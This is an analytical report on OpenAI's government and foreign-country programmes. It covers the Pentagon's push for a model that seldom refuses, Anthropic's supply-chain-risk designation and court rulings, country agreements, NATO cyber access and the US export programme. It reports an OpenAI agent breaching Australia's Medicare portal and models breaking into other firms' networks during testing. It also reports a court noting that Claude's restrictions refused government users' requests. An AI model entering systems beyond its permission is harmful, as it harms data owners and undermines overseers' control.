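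OpenAI and the department may both be right, since agencies sometimes release the wrong files. Publishing the signed P00003 with that section visible would settle the matter. The later agreement for classified networks has a section on mission models under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

According to both accounts, the department wanted a model that seldom refuses. Some of this is understandable, because the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for airstrikes and a military planner may have lawful reasons to ask. The phrase doesn't set a numerical target or identify which refusals should be removed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks it likely means "little or no safeguards".

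### What happened to the company that refused

Anthropic's experience shows how much pressure the government can put on a supplier that insists on its own terms. The military had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had relaxed its rules for national-security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline of events on a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. President Trump had already told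 all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The government had never before applied this label to an American company. OpenAI opposed the decision and said it had asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms OpenAI had received.

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. She described the government's evidence as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin also noted that the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported.

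On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the second law 2–1. That law defines a supply-chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate", and Anthropic argued that it was aimed at hostile actors. The majority held that the law did not require bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from CCIA, a technology trade association, quotes the majority as saying that the test was what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

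Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, makes a serious case for the department's position. It argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. A commander can't plan an operation around a tool that might refuse partway through. But this reasoning better supports choosing another supplier than applying a label that also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their military work.

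On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by late November, although Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree. For now, the Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic stands, but civilian agencies can buy Claude, as Anthropic's October deal with GSA shows.

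The government's power has practical limits too. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. The military had become too dependent on the model to drop it immediately.

The appeal ruling also matters for OpenAI because the department could reuse its argument against Anthropic if OpenAI's safety stack blocked a lawful request that the department considered important. OpenAI may therefore keep its "full discretion" only as long as the department tolerates how the company uses it.

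### Who judges the risks?

Khlaaf told The Intercept that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far had offered little evidence. In Khlaaf's view, the companies tended to emphasise risks that serve their own interests, such as an AI arms race, which encourages governments to buy more AI. Khlaaf also doubts that companies whose models broke into other firms' networks during testing are fit to design the military's safeguards.

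Khlaaf's criticism also applies to limits imposed by companies. Khlaaf is worried that private corporations have gained a say in decisions about targeting and what restrains the military, which are ultimately the state's responsibility. On that point Khlaaf is closer to the Defense Department than to Anthropic, but Khlaaf wants the risks to be independently assessed, while the department wants to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

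Anthropic's exclusion makes the conflict of interest worse. A supplier already has a commercial reason to play down its product's faults, and now it also has reason to fear losing the customer over an inconvenient safeguard. The department has an interest in models that refuse less.

An independent evaluator with security clearance could test the deployed models, check how often the safeguards block lawful and unlawful requests, and report to Congress. The Intercept did not describe such a role in the documents it obtained, though the redactions could conceal one.

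## What foreign governments are offered and how it differs

OpenAI for Countries' first offer to foreign governments was quite different from what OpenAI sells to US agencies. That difference is better evidence than the launch dates that the programme isn't simply OpenAI for Government sold abroad. OpenAI announced the foreign programme 40 days before OpenAI for Government, but ChatGPT Gov was already three months old by then.

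In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) placed OpenAI for Countries inside Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. It offered to help countries build data centres on their own territory and to supply a ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, for citizens rather than civil servants. A start-up fund would combine local money with OpenAI's. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI would coordinate this work with the US government and promised to keep improving its security and safety controls. It wanted ten projects in the first phase.

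Apart from the promise on security, OpenAI for Government includes none of this. US agencies buy software for their own staff, and Pennsylvania, for example, got ChatGPT without being asked to help pay for a data centre. The two programmes became more similar later, when some foreign governments began to sign up for help with their own administration.

### From data centres to civil servants

The first agreement, with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025, followed the original design closely. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, of which OpenAI expected 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. The project's partners included the Emirati company G42 and the American chipmaker Nvidia. The UAE would also invest in Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI promised to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but did not give a price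 or explain what residents would get that they did not already have.

In July 2025 the United Kingdom signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which is not legally binding, to look for uses of AI in public services and explore investment in data centres. In October OpenAI announced that the Ministry of Justice would give ChatGPT Enterprise to 2,500 civil servants and that British customers could choose to have their data stored in the UK. The ministry's deal was much closer to OpenAI's US business, because it provided the same basic product that US agencies got for $1, with no start-up fund or investment in Stargate attached.

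OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany in September 2025. It resembles ChatGPT Gov in that public bodies would use OpenAI's models in an environment designed to meet domestic rules. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's Azure technology in Germany, would host the service. The companies planned to launch it in 2026, and SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI processors. A German ministry would deal with a German operator but still depend on Microsoft for the cloud software and on OpenAI for the model.

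Chile's agreement has much the same aims as the US programme but commits the parties to little. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum with Altman on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork, train civil servants to use it safely, and possibly give start-ups technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set goals and draw up a first work plan. The memorandum is not binding, and OpenAI wrote that it "sets no investment or purchasing commitment".

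The first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay for any specific projects they decide to develop, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). This carries some of the same lock-in risk as the $1 deal in the United States, but less for now, because the Chilean government has not agreed to roll anything out.

The memorandum still caused a political dispute. CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* reports that opposition party leader Gael Yeomans accused Lincolao of signing it behind the country's back without explaining how it would protect Chileans' personal data. Members of Congress asked why the ministry had chosen OpenAI. The comptroller general, who checks the legality of government actions, gave the ministry ten days to hand over its records. Lincolao replied that the agreement does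 not involve sharing data or buying services, and that any later purchase would go through competitive tender. If the ministry keeps to that, rival suppliers will have a chance to bid, which they did not have when GSA changed a reseller's price list.

Other countries have made different agreements. In May 2026 Malta agreed to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid consumer version, which fits the original idea of serving the public. Singapore's memorandum reverses the original flow of money, with OpenAI committing more than S$300 million to the country's AI industry, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Even the UAE has moved closer to the US model. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four more deals with OpenAI, and Constantin says the subjects they cover include permits, an ordinary government task.

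The table compares the US programme with the UAE, British, German and Chilean agreements.

| | OpenAI for Government | OpenAI for Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the models | Public employees and military staff | UAE: the public and several industries, as well as government. UK, Germany and Chile: mainly public employees |
| Hosting | OpenAI's own service, the agency's Azure space or Amazon's government cloud | UAE: new data centres in Abu Dhabi. UK: OpenAI's service, with optional local storage. Germany: Delos Cloud. Chile: not yet agreed |
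| Price | Half price for usage until the end of 2028 | No common price. Chile: first stage free, specific projects paid |
| Training | Courses, onboarding and help from consulting firms | A main purpose of the Chilean memorandum |
| Embedded staff | OpenAI engineers, under the Defense Department contract | Chile: a joint team to plan the work |
| Legal force | Binding contracts and orders | UK and Chile: non-binding memoranda. Germany: a service that public bodies can choose to buy |
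| Military use | All lawful purposes, within OpenAI's stated limits | UK: defence and security named as possible areas. Chile: civilian administration |
| Role of the US government | Customer | UAE: helped to develop the agreement. Chile: supports it through an export programme |

OpenAI for Government sells a fairly standard set of products on published terms, while OpenAI for Countries is closer to a series of separate negotiations. What a government would get depends on its individual agreement, and in Chile's case the important terms do not exist yet.

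### NATO's cyber-defence access

NATO's access to OpenAI's cyber-defence models resembles the US programme more than most of the country agreements do. NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access through Daybreak, which OpenAI also opened to US government bodies. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November 2026. This peak figure does not measure how much the models help.

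European cyber agencies have provided better evidence of usefulness than the surveys of time saved in Pennsylvania and North Carolina. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two EU bodies used models from several companies to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. This evidence is stronger because the maintainers checked specific findings instead of estimating a benefit. It does not show how much OpenAI's models contributed, because the review also used other companies' models.

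Poland's national cyber-response team used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. The team's researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems, and MikroTik then released fixes. Ukraine's digital ministry and agencies in France and Germany also have access to Daybreak.

OpenAI offers this access for defence, but some of the work is close to military operations. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. Zorz describes these as agents for "cyber operations", with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. "Cyber operations" can include attacks as well as defence.

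The head of NATO's communications agency, Dylan Browne, said that measuring use and costs would help it "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions".

### The US export programme behind the Chilean agreement

OpenAI wrote in its Chilean announcement that the US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program supports the partnership and that OpenAI is an "anchor partner" of the programme. The programme was called the American AI Exports Program until the department adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI) in 2026.

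Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), groups of companies put together a complete package for foreign buyers, covering hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The department then decides whether promoting the package would serve the US national interest. The International Trade Administration says companies submitted 78 applications. The department named the first 33 groups on 16 November, the day Lincolao signed the Chilean memorandum.

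US officials offer the approved packages to foreign governments from what the department calls a "menu". Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that a chosen group also gets faster review of its export licences and priority when officials refer projects for federal financing. The department does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support with a single deal without offering the full package.

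In return, the department wants the technology to be largely American. The lead company must be based in the United States. Hardware should normally have at least 51% US content, and US persons or companies must normally own and control at least 51% of the AI model's owner. Companies from "countries of concern", such as China, cannot join a group.

A foreign company can provide the main hardware or the model only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its home country. For example, a German company's model could be part of a package for Germany if the department agreed that this served US interests, but it could not be part of a package for Chile.

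These conditions apply to sellers. Buyers commit to building public services on technology that the US government can regulate. One of the programme's stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from American adversaries, but a country that switches may simply come to depend on American technology instead.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the programme in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) as sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world" and said it would cement America's position as the "indispensable engine" of AI for its allies. Those two aims are hard to reconcile, because a country that cannot do without a foreign supplier has limited control over the systems that supplier provides.

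Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Chile illustrates their concern. OpenAI had already signed a memorandum with the UK before the export programme opened, so it is unclear what American support added to a free first stage of training. Export licensing would matter much more if Chile later wanted a large data centre. In November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department agreed with Qatar to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

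### What a country controls when its data stays at home

OpenAI argues that local data centres support the "sovereignty of a country's data" and make it easier to adapt AI to local needs. Both points have some merit, since a government may be legally unable to send health records abroad, and a model that works poorly in the national language is of little use to many citizens. Few countries can build a model that competes with the best American ones, so many must in practice choose between foreign suppliers. OpenAI presents itself as an alternative to authoritarian suppliers that would use AI to consolidate power.

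OpenAI keeps control of the model even when a country stores its data locally. OpenAI writes in its security paper for the programme that nobody will gain access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It will also assess the risks of each new model before deployment, and it warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain locations. A partner country could therefore help pay for a data centre and still not get OpenAI's strongest model.

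These controls make sense because a powerful model is valuable to thieves and hostile states, and every additional data centre is another place from which someone could steal it. But the controls also prevent the host government from copying the model and running it independently if OpenAI withdraws. OpenAI can't remove this risk for its partners without giving up much of the security it promises.

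The US government can also restrict exports of American models, as it did in 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national-security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to reactivate the models for the companies and agencies that used them (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The restrictions were temporary and did not target OpenAI, but a foreign ministry that relied on either model for daily work would have had no say in when it came back.

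Local storage doesn't fully protect the data either. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American authorities can use a warrant or court order to make a US company hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The German arrangement offers more protection than a server OpenAI runs, because an SAP subsidiary operates the cloud, but it does less to protect Germany from an export restriction on the model.

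Using several suppliers would help if one of them raised its prices or withdrew a product. It would help much less against a decision by the US government if all the suppliers were American. To protect itself against such a decision, a country would need a model it could run without the supplier, such as an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Nobody could switch that model off from abroad, but it may be less capable than the best commercial one, and the country would have to secure and maintain it. The export programme allows open-weight models in its packages unless they come from a country of concern.

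Some governments are likely to want this kind of protection. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns that countries may see American attempts to build long-term partnerships as coercive. It names Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria among those with strong reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing. In Chile, Lincolao responded that the ministry is working with several partners to build the country's own capabilities. That could reduce dependence if Chilean staff learn skills they can use with any model, but training in one company's product would reduce it less.

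### "Democratic AI" in the Emirates

OpenAI's choice of the UAE as its first partner undermined its claim to be spreading "democratic AI". The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties, and its citizens cannot vote the government out. OpenAI had defined democratic AI in its launch announcement partly as "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". Two weeks later, it announced the UAE agreement and described the partnership as "rooted in democratic values".

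OpenAI could reasonably argue that refusing the UAE would not have made the country more democratic and might have sent it to a Chinese supplier. The agreement also gave the US government some influence over the project and brought investment to the United States. These are arguments for an alliance, but they don't show how the agreement would stop the Emirati state from using AI to control people.

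The security paper is more consistent with the choice. In it, OpenAI refers to "U.S.-built democratic AI", which makes the technology's origin seem more important than the political system of the country that uses it. The democratic label would be easier to defend if OpenAI published specific limits on surveillance by the UAE government. It has published such limits for the Defense Department, but they protect Americans. The Stargate UAE announcement contains none for people living in the Emirates.

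### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

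Keeping data in the country would not have solved this problem. Data-residency terms cover where a supplier stores its customers' information and do not require it to report that one of its agents has entered somebody else's system. A non-binding memorandum like Chile's could include a promise to report such incidents, but the government could not enforce it in court.

Australia has stronger options. It can pass a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents within days, with fines for those that don't. It can also make prompt reporting and access to records a condition of selling to Australian agencies. OpenAI would have a commercial reason to comply as long as it wanted Australian customers.

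Australia can't easily check for itself what an agent did. If the records are on OpenAI's systems in the United States, Australian investigators need the company's cooperation or help from American authorities to see them. A reporting deadline helps only if OpenAI notices the breach, so Australia would also need to require monitoring.
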